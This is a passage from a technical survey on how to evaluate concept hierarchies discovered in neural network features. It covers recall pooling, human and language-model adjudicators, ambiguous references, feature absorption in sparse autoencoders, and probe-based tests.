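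Suppose a reference has 200 links and a method finds 55 of them, for a recall of 0.28. Of the 200, 40 involve a concept with too few examples, and another 50 involve a concept that no probe can read. Excluding these leaves 110 links, and if all 55 found links are among them, recall is 0.50. The lower figure shows how much of the reference this method recovers from this network, while the higher one is a fairer measure of the method.

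A probe may fail because its training labels are incomplete, as with the unlabelled sofas, and the evaluator then removes a concept that the network does encode. A very flexible probe may succeed by learning from the labels a concept that the network doesn't encode. Simple linear probes reduce this risk, and training the same kind of probe on shuffled labels shows how well it can score without any real signal. Even if probes can read both concepts in a link, the network may not represent one as more general than the other, so some of the remaining links may still be unfair targets.

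The evaluator should set the probe's passing score before seeing the methods' results and compare all methods on the same set of links. Otherwise, a method could gain recall just because its hardest concepts were removed.

### Pooling links from several methods

The evaluator can also get a better denominator for recall by pooling the valid links from several methods. The evaluator adjudicates each method's unlisted links, adds every valid link to the pool, and measures each method's recall against it.

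Suppose A finds 80 valid links and B finds 70, with 40 found by both. The pool then has 110 valid links, so recall is 0.73 for A and 0.64 for B. These figures are upper limits on true recall, because any valid links that both methods missed would enlarge the denominator.

The overlap gives a rough idea of how many valid links are missing. B found 40 of A's 80 valid links. If B is as likely to find a link that A missed as one that A found, it finds about half of all valid links, so there are about 140 in total and recall falls to 0.57 for A and 0.50 for B. However, methods rarely miss links independently. Methods that rely on co-activation tend to miss the same links because of absorption, which makes their overlap too large and the estimated total too small.

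It is therefore best to pool methods that work differently. *Evaluating the Complementarity of Taxonomic Relation Extraction Methods Across Different Languages* (Granada, Vieira and colleagues, 2018) compared seven ways of extracting hierarchies from the same texts, partly to see whether they find different links. Some methods search for phrases like "X such as Y", which are fairly accurate but rare. Others use the form of a word, placing "speedboat" under "boat", and others compare the contexts in which words occur. For neural networks, a comparable mix might include links from co-activation, links from feature directions and a hierarchical clustering.

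Pooling is harder with features than with words, because two SAEs don't share a list of features. If both find a concept that the reference lacks, the evaluator has to match the two features, for instance by comparing the inputs on which they fire. Otherwise the pool will contain the same link twice.

A pool also puts later methods at a disadvantage, because they may find valid links that are in neither the pool nor the original reference. Someone has to judge the new links, add the valid ones to the pool and recompute every method's recall.

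### People as adjudicators

Human judgments depend on the instructions annotators are given. In the second TExEval, a link had to be a true "is a" relation, relevant to the subject and not too generic. Under this rule, food → lemon was wrong, because lemons belong more precisely under fruit. The rule is reasonable for building a taxonomy, but it would penalise a discovered graph for skipping a level even when the ancestor is right. Only one annotator judged each pair, so the results don't show how often two people would have agreed.

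Human judges also reject valid items. In Hovy and colleagues' animal test, WordNet contained about 720 of the 913 harvested terms. The judges accepted 649 terms, 48 of which were not in WordNet, so they must have rejected about 120 terms that WordNet contained. Hovy and colleagues suggest that the judges may not have recognised some correct animal terms. Evaluators can detect this kind of error by mixing links from the reference into the sample without telling the judges which they are.

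For large graphs, evaluators often turn to crowd workers. Wittenmayer and colleagues used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to test the links in their CFM hierarchy. They hired workers in the United States with at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 98%. Each question showed two features, each represented by the three images that activated it most strongly, with the active regions highlighted. Workers rated how related the features were from 1 to 5. They divided the features into five groups by how often they fire and sampled equally from each, so frequent features did not dominate.

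The plan was to have five people rate each of the 1,100 pairs, and 158 participants remained after quality checks. Participants received two dollars for a set of 20 questions, which was estimated to take five minutes, or 15 seconds per question. That may be enough time to see that "turtle" and "turtle shell" are related, but it's short for deciding which of two unfamiliar features is more general.

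An evaluator can't use the study's ratings to count the valid links for a precision correction, because the workers rated only relatedness. The evaluator also can't use the random pairs to estimate how often workers accept false links, because the researchers had already used those pairs to exclude participants. An evaluator needs one set of control pairs to remove careless workers and another to measure the errors of those who stay.

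### Language models as adjudicators

Language models are cheaper and can check every link, but they may accept links that only sound plausible. For example, *RaTE* (Gao and Langlais, 2023), an early method, gave BERT sentences with a blank, such as "mussel is a type of …", and counted a link as valid if the parent was among the model's ten best guesses for any of several sentences. For this sentence, the top five guesses were, in order, "fish", "dish", "seafood", "meat" and "soup", so all five would pass as parents of mussel.

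The wording of the sentence also mattered a great deal. For shrimp, "seafood" ranked anywhere from 3rd to 4,407th. Gao and Langlais still report that their scores correlate well with human judgements of seven taxonomies of restaurant terms, and that the scores fall when they add errors to a taxonomy. Errors on single links can average out over a whole taxonomy, so these results support using the scores to rank taxonomies more than they support using them to judge single links.

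More recent models follow instructions and can grade a link directly. In *LITE*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o scoring criteria and three worked examples. They shuffled the order of sibling concepts, scored each part of a taxonomy three times and averaged the results. On three taxonomies, GPT-4o's scores for the validity of parent-child links correlated with human experts' scores at 0.84 to 0.92, compared with 0.72 to 0.83 when the prompt contained only the taxonomy.

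When Zhang and colleagues reversed every link in a taxonomy, the average validity score from GPT-4o fell from 5.94 to 0.12, close to the experts' 0.15. The words were as related as before, so GPT-4o was not simply scoring how related they were. Random rearrangement lowered the average to 1.60. Both changes create blatant errors, and a false link such as fish → dolphin is a harder test because it sounds plausible and runs from the general to the specific.

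Some evidence suggests that GPT-4o is too generous with borderline cases. On a large computer science taxonomy, it often accepted links such as tool → 3D modelling software when it had no worked examples. Removing the examples raised the average validity score it gave from 5.68 to 6.89, but its correlation with the experts fell only from 0.90 to 0.88. A high correlation therefore doesn't rule out leniency, since adding a point to every score leaves the ranking of the links unchanged.

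The precision correction uses the share of unlisted links that are valid, so a lenient judge inflates corrected precision even if it ranks links well. If a judge accepts 95% of valid links and 30% of invalid ones, it would accept about 70% of A's unlisted links when 62% are valid, and 42% of B's when 19% are valid. The corrected precisions would be 0.84 for A and 0.79 for B, instead of 0.80 and 0.70. The gap halves because B has more invalid links for the judge to accept.

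An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can undo this:

valid share = (a − f) / (h − f)

Here a is the share of unlisted links that the judge accepts, and h and f are the shares of valid and invalid links that it accepts. For A, (0.70 − 0.30)/(0.95 − 0.30) recovers 0.62. To estimate h and f, careful human judges can label a random sample of the same unlisted links. Deliberately false links are a useful extra test if they are hard to reject, since random pairs would make f look too small. Examples include siblings presented as parent and child, or concepts that often appear together, such as field and cow.

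A judge that sees only the features' names may also be misled, because the naming method can make a link sound plausible. Wittenmayer and colleagues name a feature by adding its direction to those of its parents and finding the closest word or phrase. This often improves the name. For example, a child of "potatoes" was named "baked potato", whereas its direction alone gave "Inspiron", a brand of computer. But adding the parents' directions also pulls the child's name towards theirs, so the names are not independent evidence for the link.

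Wittenmayer and colleagues avoided this problem by showing their judge, GPT-5.5, images instead of names. They also let it answer that the relation was unclear, which it did for nearly half of the coherent pairs. But they showed it only pairs that the method had linked, so its false acceptance rate is unknown. Its agreement with people is also unknown, because it judged direction while the crowd workers rated relatedness. Asking GPT-5.5 and people the same question about the same few hundred pairs, with some false pairs included and the order of the two features randomized, would provide the missing error rates.

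## When the reference is ambiguous

Two careful judges can disagree about a link in the reference without either making a mistake. For example, a judge who takes chicken → egg to mean that an egg is a kind of chicken will reject it, but one who takes it to mean that eggs belong to the topic of chickens will accept it. Adding more judges won't resolve the disagreement until someone decides what the link should mean.

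### What a hierarchical link can mean

Artificial intelligence researchers met this problem decades ago in semantic networks, which store knowledge as graphs of concepts joined by links, many labelled "is-a". In *What is-a is and isn't*, Brachman (1983) catalogued the common interpretations of these links and pointed out that they could mean different things in systems that looked very similar. He proposed breaking is-a into its components and building networks from those instead.

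*Aspects of the Taxonomic Relation in the Biomedical Domain* (Burgun and Bodenreider, 2001) lists six meanings that Brachman described for links between general concepts. One is subset: every rooster belongs to the set of birds. Another is conceptual containment: being a bird is part of what it means to be a rooster. The two relations usually hold together. But in the kitchen images where mince always appears with rice, the images with mince are a subset of the images with rice, though rice is not part of the meaning of mince. Activation coverage tests for something close to the subset relation. The reconstruction condition, which tests whether the child's direction contains the parent's, is closer to conceptual containment. So when the two criteria give different results for a link, they may be testing different relations.

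Coverage also allows exceptions. With a threshold of 0.9, a parent can be inactive on a tenth of its child's inputs, so the link means "is generally a". Burgun and Bodenreider show how such links produce false ancestors. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a large collection of medical vocabularies, lists Addison's disease as an autoimmune disease. Many cases are autoimmune, but tuberculosis can also cause it. Tuberculous Addison's disease is a kind of Addison's disease, so following the links upwards wrongly classifies it as an autoimmune disease.

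Part links cause similar trouble. Cao, Yamada and colleagues note that hypernymy is transitive (a kind of a kind of bird is a bird) but "part of" is not. A finger is part of a violinist and a violinist is part of an orchestra, but few people would call the finger part of the orchestra. An evaluator who adds part links to the reference should compute ancestor pairs from the kind-of links only and score each part link separately.

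### Pools, eggs and angels

In the "pool" group that Grandien and colleagues found in CLIP, billiards also has two narrower concepts below it, so the group contains five links. The table gives their scores under two readings, assuming that both links below billiards are valid.

| Discovered link | By word: do people call it a pool? | By kind of thing: is it a body of water? |
|---|---|---|
| pool → swimming pools | Valid | Valid |
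| pool → fishing ponds | Valid | Valid |
| pool → billiards | Valid | Invalid |
| billiards → two narrower concepts | Both valid | Both valid |
| **Link precision** | 5/5 = 1.00 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| **Ancestor precision** | 7/7 = 1.00 | 4/7 = 0.57 |

Ancestor precision falls further because everything below billiards also has "pool" as a false ancestor. If the evaluator matched "pool" to the game instead, all three links from pool would fail, including the one to billiards, which should run the other way because pool is a form of billiards. Link precision would drop to 0.40, so the choice of sense alone can move the score from 0.40 to 1.00.

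The group succeeds when the reference is read by word, which fits Grandien and colleagues' view that the shared word caused the grouping. But the cause could also be appearance, since a billiard table and a swimming pool are both flat, brightly coloured rectangles. One could look for the same group in DINOv2, which learned from images without captions, and in a CLIP-style model trained on captions in a language that has unrelated words for the two. If the group appeared in neither, the shared word would be the likely cause.

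The feature fails under the reading by kind of thing, which means it is not a detector for bodies of water. Suppressing it to remove swimming pools would probably affect billiards as well.

The "chicken" feature has links to roosters, hens and eggs below it. Roosters and hens are kinds of chicken, but eggs are not, so the egg link is valid only under Grandien and colleagues' wider definition of a link. Their graph procedure required a weighted coverage of at least 0.9, so the chicken feature must be active on most of the inputs that activate the egg feature. Many pictures of eggs have no chicken in them, so the parent feature is probably broader than its name, something like "chickens and what comes from them", and the error may be in the name instead of the link. This could be tested by checking whether the feature activates on pictures of eggs with no bird in view. Grandien and colleagues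 add that a model's confidence that an image shows an egg can be higher than its confidence that a chicken laid it, so an egg feature may reasonably activate more strongly than its parent.

Angels belong with birds in a grouping by appearance, though not in a biological taxonomy. If the hierarchy groups concepts by appearance, the parent feature may respond to wings and feathers. An evaluator could check whether it also fires on people in feathered costumes, and whether it still fires on birds whose wings are hidden. If it responds to the costumes and misses those birds, "winged figures" would be a better name than "birds", and the link to angels would be correct.

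### Several good taxonomies of the same things

Even when people agree that the links in a hierarchy mean "is a kind of", they still have to decide which properties define a kind. Burgun and Bodenreider give the example of bacteria, which are classified partly by shape (cocci are spherical, bacilli are rod-shaped) and by how they react to a standard stain, because these properties help people identify a sample. Grouping bacteria by their genes serves a different purpose. A network trained on microscope images would probably learn shape and stain first, so scoring it against a genetic reference would penalize groups that microbiologists find useful.

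Appearance can also hide a biological difference. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled ImageNet's validation images and found a sidewinder, an American rattlesnake, labelled as a "Saharan horned viper". The two species look nearly identical to non-experts because they evolved similar features separately. The annotators confirmed the correction by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. A feature that fires on both snakes could be a good visual concept but a poor biological one.

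Some categories cut across each other. The UMLS places "livestock", "pests", "male animal" and "transgenic animal" directly under "animal", alongside the biological groups. A bull is livestock, a male animal and a mammal, so a method could correctly return any of these as its parent.

Taxonomies also differ in how many levels they put between two concepts. In the UMLS, "corridor" comes directly under manufactured object, whose only subtypes are medical devices, research devices and clinical drugs. Its designers deliberately kept the number of categories small. WordNet has far more levels, and some of its paths are odd. In version 1.6, the path up from fever runs through symptom, evidence, information and cognition to psychological feature. A method scored against this hierarchy would get no credit for placing fever under "physical condition", though most doctors would prefer that parent.

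The depth can also vary within one taxonomy. Volkov and colleagues used shared WordNet parents to divide ImageNet's classes among annotators, but had to revise the groups heavily because many of the groupings made little sense and the levels were uneven. They ended up with 97 groups of between 1 and 59 classes. Dogs split naturally into groups such as terriers, hounds and retrievers, but the researchers found no similarly clean division for birds and kept all 59 bird classes in one group. A method that nests its dog features and leaves its bird features flat has done much the same as these researchers. Ancestor scores are fairer than link scores in such cases.

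### Ambiguous labels

Input labels can also be ambiguous, which affects how features are matched to concepts before anyone scores a link. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) compared two human relabellings of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, ReImageNet (by Volkov and colleagues) and ReaL (from 2020). The original label is wrong for 11.1% of images under ReImageNet and 15.7% under ReaL. In ReImageNet, another 30% have a correct label but show several labelled objects.

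Wrong labels are especially common where models disagree with them. Guo ran 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet labels and found 1,892 images whose label none of them predicted. Of those with a clear ReImageNet annotation, 61% had the wrong ImageNet label. When a promising feature repeatedly contradicts the labels, many of those labels may well be wrong too, so an evaluator should inspect some of the images before concluding that the feature is wrong.

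For ReImageNet, Volkov and colleagues report that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, 33.3% of images show several classes, and 3.8% show none of the 1,000 classes. Guo's 11.1% comes from the same annotations but excludes images with an unsure annotation. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), an earlier partial relabelling, covered 625 classes and found several classes in roughly 40% of images and no correct class in about 5%. Four relabelling efforts from 2020 and 2021 found several classes in only 11.0% to 21.6% of images.

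These differences partly reflect the instructions given to annotators. Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher figure to first asking annotators to label every visible object. They later restricted the task to objects that stand out at first sight, because the labels depended on how hard each annotator looked. A photograph has no single correct count of objects, and a feature that fires on a tiny pair of socks in the background could be right under the first instruction and wrong under the second.

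Some of ImageNet's classes also overlap:

| Classes | Relation | How Volkov and colleagues label them |
|---|---|---|
| Elephant and tusker | One is a subclass of the other | Most specific class; broader class added automatically |
| Computer keyboard and space bar | One is part of the other | Both classes |
| Laptop and notebook computer | Near-synonyms | Either class, treated as equivalent |

Near-synonyms limit the scores of even perfect features. Suppose "laptop" and "notebook computer" have 50 images each, and a feature fires on all 100 and nothing else. Its precision for "laptop" is 0.50 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.67. One-to-one matching would also leave the other class without a feature. Merging the two classes before matching fixes both problems.

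A class name can also misdescribe its images. The class "tiger cat" contains striped tabbies, oncillas (small wild cats) and tigers. WordNet places tiger cats among domestic animals, so every tiger in this class also gets the false label "domestic animal". A feature for domestic animals that correctly ignores the tigers would lose recall.

### Remedies and their costs

The evaluator can choose one relation before scoring, which takes little work and is close to what Brachman proposed. They choose a test sentence, such as "an x is a kind of y", and apply it to both the reference and the discovered links. But sensible links of other types, such as chicken → egg, then count as errors. Reporting precision separately for each type of link avoids this, but someone has to sort the links by hand because the methods covered so far don't name the relation.

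Sense-tagged inputs help when the ambiguity comes from a word with several meanings. With separate sets of examples for billiard tables and swimming pools, an evaluator can see whether the pool feature fires on both. Text needs a sense-tagged corpus such as SemCor, and rare senses will have few examples. Some earlier studies avoided the need for sense tags by testing only words with a single sense, but Cao, Yamada and colleagues point out that most words in ordinary text have several.

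Tagging the text correctly doesn't guarantee that the network distinguishes the senses. Cao, Yamada and colleagues describe an experiment by Garcia (2021) that used sentences such as "we're going to the airport by coach". If BERT represents the meaning well, its vector for "coach" should be closer to its vector for "bus" in the same sentence than to its vector for "bicycle". This was true in fewer than half of the cases. A feature that mixes meanings may therefore accurately describe the network.

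When a concept has several defensible parents, the evaluator can accept any of them. Dog, for example, would count as correctly placed under either canine or domestic animal. This makes a random guess more likely to succeed. With 50 possible parents, a guess succeeds 2% of the time if one is acceptable and 6% if three are, so the evaluator has to calculate the chance baseline using the same sets of acceptable parents.

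Accepting more answers may also help some methods more than others. When Volkov and colleagues replaced ImageNet's single labels with their own sets of labels, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while EVA-02, an image classifier trained on ImageNet labels, stayed at about 91%. The new labels also corrected mistakes, so leniency explains only part of the gain. Still, anyone who compares methods should report scores under both the strict and the lenient rule.

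Graded judgements replace the yes or no with a number, such as the share of people who accept a link. Precision is the average of these shares. If everyone accepts pool → swimming pools, 80% accept fishing ponds and 30% accept billiards, the three links together score 0.70. This method needs many judgements. For example, CIFAR-10H, a set of human labels that Guo also uses, has about 50 votes for each image. An average can also hide why people disagree, since a score of 0.5 could come from ten people who are all unsure or from two groups of five who are certain of opposite answers. The evaluator should keep the individual answers and ask people which relation they had in mind.

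Finally, an evaluator can score the same graph against several references and report the spread. Guo does this with the two relabellings. Among the images that every classifier got wrong, 61% are mislabelled under ReImageNet and 69% under ReaL, so the main finding holds under both. If method A beats method B under every reference, the ambiguity doesn't affect their ranking. If the order changes, the evaluator has to say which reading suits the purpose. Each extra reference requires another round of matching, and the spread will look too small if the references share a source, as WordNet and ImageNet do.

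### Agreement between annotators as a ceiling

A score should be compared with what a competent person would get on the same test. Guo reports that ReImageNet and ReaL agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of images. Combined with the two error rates, this gives approximately the following:

| | ReaL: label right | ReaL: label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **ReImageNet: label right** | 79.6% | 9.3% |
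| **ReImageNet: label wrong** | 4.7% | 6.4% |

Most labels are right, so two annotators would often agree by chance. Chance agreement is 0.889 × 0.843 + 0.111 × 0.157 = 0.77. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.86 − 0.77) / (1 − 0.77) ≈ 0.40

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so 0.40 is modest for two large human efforts. Scoring ReImageNet's list of wrong labels against ReaL's gives an F1 of 2 × 6.4 / (11.1 + 15.7) = 0.48. A program that reached 0.48 would match ReaL as well as a full human relabelling does, even though 0.48 is well below the maximum of 1.

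The same comparison works for hierarchies. A second expert arranges the reference's concepts without seeing its links, and the evaluator scores the expert's hierarchy the same way as the method's. If the expert's link F1 is 0.75, a method with 0.70 is close to human performance, and further gains may only reflect a closer match to the preferences of whoever built the reference. This requires a second set of annotations, though a random sample of branches may be enough.

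This ceiling is only approximate, because a perfect method can exceed it. Suppose two annotators are each right with probability q and make mistakes independently. They agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.86 when q is about 0.92. A method that was always right would agree with each of them about 92% of the time. A score above the agreement between annotators is therefore not in itself a sign of cheating.

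Annotators' mistakes are often correlated, and shared mistakes raise their agreement. ReaL's raters accepted or rejected classes that a set of models had proposed, and ReImageNet's annotators saw model predictions while they worked, so both groups may have repeated some of the models' errors. Even trained annotators change their minds when challenged. In a case study by Volkov and colleagues, annotators reconsidered difficult images on which GPT-4o's answer differed from theirs, and in about half of the cases they adopted that answer or added it to their own.

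## Testing known parent-child relations

An evaluator can avoid disputes about pools and angels by testing only relations that nobody doubts. For example, every elephant is an animal, Cairo is in Egypt, and the word "short" begins with S. Checking whether features are consistent with such facts requires neither a complete reference hierarchy nor an adjudicator. The results apply only to the chosen relations, so they don't establish whether the rest of a graph is right.

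### Why sparsity rewards absorption

When an SAE's animal feature fails to fire on an elephant, absorption is a likely cause. The training objective favors absorption because an SAE can then reconstruct the same activations with fewer active features.

Suppose a network represents "animal" by a direction a and "elephant" by a direction e. Both have length 1, and they are orthogonal. An input with some other animal has the activation a (leaving out whatever marks the species), and an input with an elephant has a + e. An SAE with two features can reconstruct both inputs exactly in two ways:

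| Features | Strengths on another animal | Strengths on an elephant | Active features on an elephant | L1 penalty on an elephant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate: a and e | Animal 1 | Animal 1, elephant 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Merged: a and (a + e)/√2 | Animal 1 | Elephant √2 | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

Older SAEs use an L1 penalty, which penalizes the total strength of the active features. In the merged case, the animal feature's encoder vector is a − e, which gives 0 on elephants and 1 on other animals, so the feature now represents "animals except elephants".

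Partial absorption also lowers the penalty. If the elephant feature absorbs half of the animal direction, the animal feature fires at 0.5 and the elephant feature at about 1.12, for a penalty of 1.62. The penalty keeps falling as absorption increases, until the animal feature no longer fires on elephants.

Merging reduces the L1 penalty only on elephants, so the incentive to merge is stronger for common children than for rare ones. The reduction is also smaller if the parent and child directions overlap. At a cosine of 0.5, the merged feature has an L1 penalty of 1.73 instead of 1.41. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, but it still has an incentive to merge because merging frees one of its k places for another feature.

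The nested dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE discourage absorption. Suppose the animal feature is in the first block and the elephant feature is in a later one. The first block has to reconstruct elephant inputs without the later blocks, and its squared error is 1 if the animal feature fires and 2 if it doesn't. There is no similar penalty for absorption when the parent and child are in the same block.

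Under full absorption, a coverage rule misses the link between "animal" and "elephant". A rule based on directions could still find it, because the merged elephant direction has a cosine of 0.71 with the animal direction. Partial absorption doesn't lower coverage if any strength above zero counts as active.

### The first-letter test

David Chanin and colleagues introduced a test for absorption in 2024 that uses the first letters of words. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, adapted it for a set of eight tests of SAEs. Their version has four steps:

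1. Train the probes. The researchers take every token in the model's vocabulary that consists of English letters, with or without a leading space, and set aside 20% for testing. On the rest, they train a linear probe for each first letter. The probe's weights give a direction p for "starts with S".
2. Find the main features. These are the single feature that best predicts the letter, plus any further feature that raises F1 by more than 0.03. The extra features allow for an SAE that has split the letter into several features.
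3. Find the missed tokens. Among the test tokens that the probe classifies correctly, the researchers look for those on which the main features supply less of p than the activation contains.
4. Find the absorbing features, which are the other active features that supply p on those tokens.

A feature supplies its strength multiplied by the cosine between its direction and p. If the main features supply M in total and the absorbing features supply A, the token's score is

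absorption = A / (A + M)

Suppose the activation for "short" contains 10 units of the S direction. The main S feature fires weakly and supplies 2, and a feature for the word "short" supplies 6. The score leaves out the remaining 2 units, so it is 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75. The SAE's overall score is the average over all test tokens that the probe classifies correctly, where tokens without absorption score zero. Published charts show one minus this average, so higher is better.

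Chanin and colleagues also measured whether removing the absorbing feature affected the model's spelling. Karvonen and colleagues dropped this test because it works only in early and middle layers. In later layers, the model has already moved the letter information to another token position, so removing the feature has no effect. Their version works at any layer, but it no longer shows that the model uses the absorbing feature.

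The formula can limit which features count as absorbing, but the published settings turn these limits off. Any active feature with even a slightly positive cosine counts, and the formula doesn't subtract the contributions of features with a negative cosine. Suppose the main feature supplies 9 of the 10 units and 30 unrelated features happen to supply 0.1 each. The score is 3/(3 + 9) = 0.25, although nothing has absorbed the letter. A low score above zero therefore may not indicate absorption. Such coincidences should raise the score more when more features are active, but Karvonen and colleagues found less absorption in SAEs with more active features, so coincidences probably don't drive their main results.

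They trained over 200 SAEs of seven types, with about 4,000 to 65,000 features each, on two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. On Gemma, Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption, and the original type with an L1 penalty had the most. Larger dictionaries had more absorption in every type, though only slightly more in Matryoshka SAEs. All of this fits the derivation. A large dictionary has more specific features that can absorb a general one, and an SAE that is allowed to use more features per input gains less by merging them.

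Reconstruction quality predicted absorption poorly. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly worse than TopK SAEs at the same sparsity. P-annealing SAEs had less absorption than Gated SAEs but recovered less of the model's performance.

The results for Pythia-160M differed substantially, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to the smaller model's weaker representations of concepts such as spelling. The test skips tokens that the probe misclassifies, so a model that spells badly also leaves fewer tokens to score. Synthetic data, where the right features are known, makes it easier to examine whether benchmark scores like these are reliable enough to rank SAEs.

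### How far letters stand for meanings

"Short begins with S" has the same logical form as "an elephant is an animal", because the specific always implies the general. The derivation depends only on this implication and suitable directions, so an SAE that absorbs first-letter features will probably absorb animal features too. First letters are also practical to test because a program can label every token without error and the labels are indisputable.

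However, the amount of absorption depends on how frequent the children are and how the directions overlap, and both may differ between letters and animals. The spelling hierarchy also has only two levels, a letter and the words that begin with it, so it can't show what happens to "animal" when "mammal" and "elephant" can both absorb it. The test gives rare tokens the same weight as common ones. If common children are more prone to absorption, the average over the vocabulary may understate how often absorption occurs in ordinary text.

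The first-letter score is therefore useful for comparing how readily SAEs absorb features, but it is weak evidence of how many semantic links a graph has lost. To estimate that loss, the evaluator can run the same steps with a probe for "animal" and a list of animal words in sentences. This takes more labelling, including sense labels for ambiguous words such as "mouse". Some methods measure partial absorption without labels, but they rely on the discovered links being correct.

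### Hierarchical consistency

A simpler test counts how often a child fires without its parent. Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026), in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, define

consistency = 1 − (times a child is active and its parent isn't) / (times a child is active)

and count over all images and all known pairs, such as building → school. The score is activation coverage pooled over the pairs, so children that fire often count for more.

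The researchers apply the formula to concept bottleneck models, which are image classifiers that first score an image on a list of named concepts and then choose a class from those scores alone. A language model proposed the concepts from the class names, so the test doesn't measure discovery. An evaluator can still use the formula on SAE features after matching them to concepts.

The HypCBM model places images and concepts in hyperbolic space, a curved space whose volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre, much as a tree's branches multiply with depth. Each concept has a cone, wider for general concepts, and is active if the image falls inside it. A setting η scales the cones, and smaller values make activation stricter. The baseline, LF-CBM, uses the cosine similarity between image and concept in a version of CLIP.

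A model that activated every concept on every image would have a consistency of 1. To rule this out, the researchers set the baseline's threshold so that it activates as many concepts on average as HypCBM. They then scored both models on pairs that WordNet confirms, 1,503 for SUN397 (a collection of photographs of scenes) and 829 for ImageNet:

| η | SUN397, LF-CBM | SUN397, HypCBM | ImageNet, LF-CBM | ImageNet, HypCBM |
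|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| 1.4 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| 1.3 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| 1.2 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

HypCBM scores higher in every row. Uyterlinde and colleagues emphasise that its relative advantage grows to over 100% as η gets stricter. But the absolute gap on SUN397 shrinks from 0.21 to 0.09, and the percentage is large because the baseline is close to zero. They also describe the activations as hierarchically consistent "by construction", but at η = 1.4, the value they chose for SUN397, the parent is missing in 46% of the cases where a child is active.

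The rule for calling a concept active can greatly affect the consistency score. On SUN397 at η = 1.5, HypCBM scored 0.84, while the baseline scored 0.44 with the same underlying network and concepts. A low score may therefore come from the activation rule rather than from what the network encodes.

The sparsity-matched baseline matches the average share of active concepts, but not how often each concept is active. HypCBM gives general concepts wider cones, so its parent concepts may be active more often. Suppose two models each activate 10% of concepts on average, but parents are active on 40% of images in the first and 10% in the second. Even if parents and children were activated independently, consistency would be 0.4 in the first model and 0.1 in the second. Matching how often each concept is active would remove this advantage. Without that control, it isn't clear how much of HypCBM's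 lead comes from activating the right parents.

The researchers also used WordNet's hypernym pairs to choose η for ImageNet, so the same source served for both tuning and testing. A lead at only the chosen setting would be suspect, but HypCBM leads at all four settings, which makes this less of a concern. On SUN397, at least, the test covers a minority of the concepts, because only 618 of the 1,935 appear in WordNet.

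For SAE features, low consistency could mean absorption or a wrong match between feature and concept. If a probe detects "building" in the images where the building feature does not activate, and the feature otherwise fits "building" well, absorption is more likely.

### Supervised ceilings

Researchers can use labels to estimate how much of a hierarchy a network encodes, for example by training a linear map to predict a name's category from its activation. The result is a practical upper limit for methods without labels.

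In an influential early study of hierarchical geometry in a language model's output vocabulary, Kiho Park and colleagues (2024) used WordNet concepts to show that the direction for a general concept and the correction for a more specific one are approximately orthogonal. Directions a and e are arranged the same way in the derivation of absorption, so this orthogonality should increase the incentive for absorption. Orthogonality alone is weak evidence of a hierarchy, because random directions in thousands of dimensions are also nearly orthogonal. It becomes informative when compared with shuffled parent-child pairs.

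*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* uses the LHE method, which measures how small changes in the activation for "Osaka" affect the model's later representation of "Japan". Averaging over many examples gives a linear map from children to parents, with a separate map for each level and subject. Inverting the map gives a direction for each parent, such as "part of Japan". LHE places each name under the parent whose direction has the largest product with the name's activation.

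The researchers trained and tested on different branches. For places, they learned the maps from Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa, so memorising which names belong to which training countries isn't enough for high accuracy. The table gives the accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over levels. The "Averaging" method uses the mean activation of a parent's known children as its direction, and the SVM is a standard linear classifier.

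| Domain | Averaging | SVM | LHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Research topics | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| People | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Organisations | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| Organisms | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.72 |

The SVM can't predict labels it has never seen, so the researchers let it train on part of the test data, and LHE still did better. For people, the SVM scored 0.63 and LHE scored 0.89, so a supervised score is better understood as a lower bound on what the network encodes than as an upper limit. The researchers also report settings that gave high scores, so the figures for LHE may be slightly too high.

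High accuracy at each level doesn't guarantee a sensible path. LHE placed Leping, a Chinese city, in India but correctly in Eastern Asia, which doesn't contain India. It also placed dolphins correctly under cetaceans, but then under fish instead of mammals. The researchers had removed relations that the model got wrong, so this mistake isn't clear evidence that the model classifies dolphins as fish. A discovery method that returned fish → dolphin could be making the same error as LHE, a linear map trained with labels.

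Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, tested the relation itself by training a linear probe to classify word pairs as hypernym, hyponym (the more specific word), synonym, antonym or unrelated. They put each pair into a neutral sentence, such as "The word A relates to B". They took 1,000 pairs of each kind from WordNet, with no word in both the training and test sets. At the best layer, accuracy on hypernyms was 0.54 for Pythia-70M, 0.56 for GPT-2 and 0.75 for Llama 3.1 8B. On hyponyms it was 0.58, 0.64 and 0.84. Random guessing would give 0.20.

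To test whether the probe detects the direction of the relation or only that the words are related, Diera and Scherp reversed the words in each pair and swapped the labels to match. In Llama, accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.81 for hypernyms and from 0.89 to 0.65 for hyponyms, while unrelated pairs stayed at 0.91. They conclude that the models encode hypernymy more robustly. Sampling is another possible cause. A random word's parent and a random word's child tend to come from different depths of WordNet, so the two classes may differ in more than direction. Whatever the cause, the original accuracy overstates how well the probe detects which word is more general.

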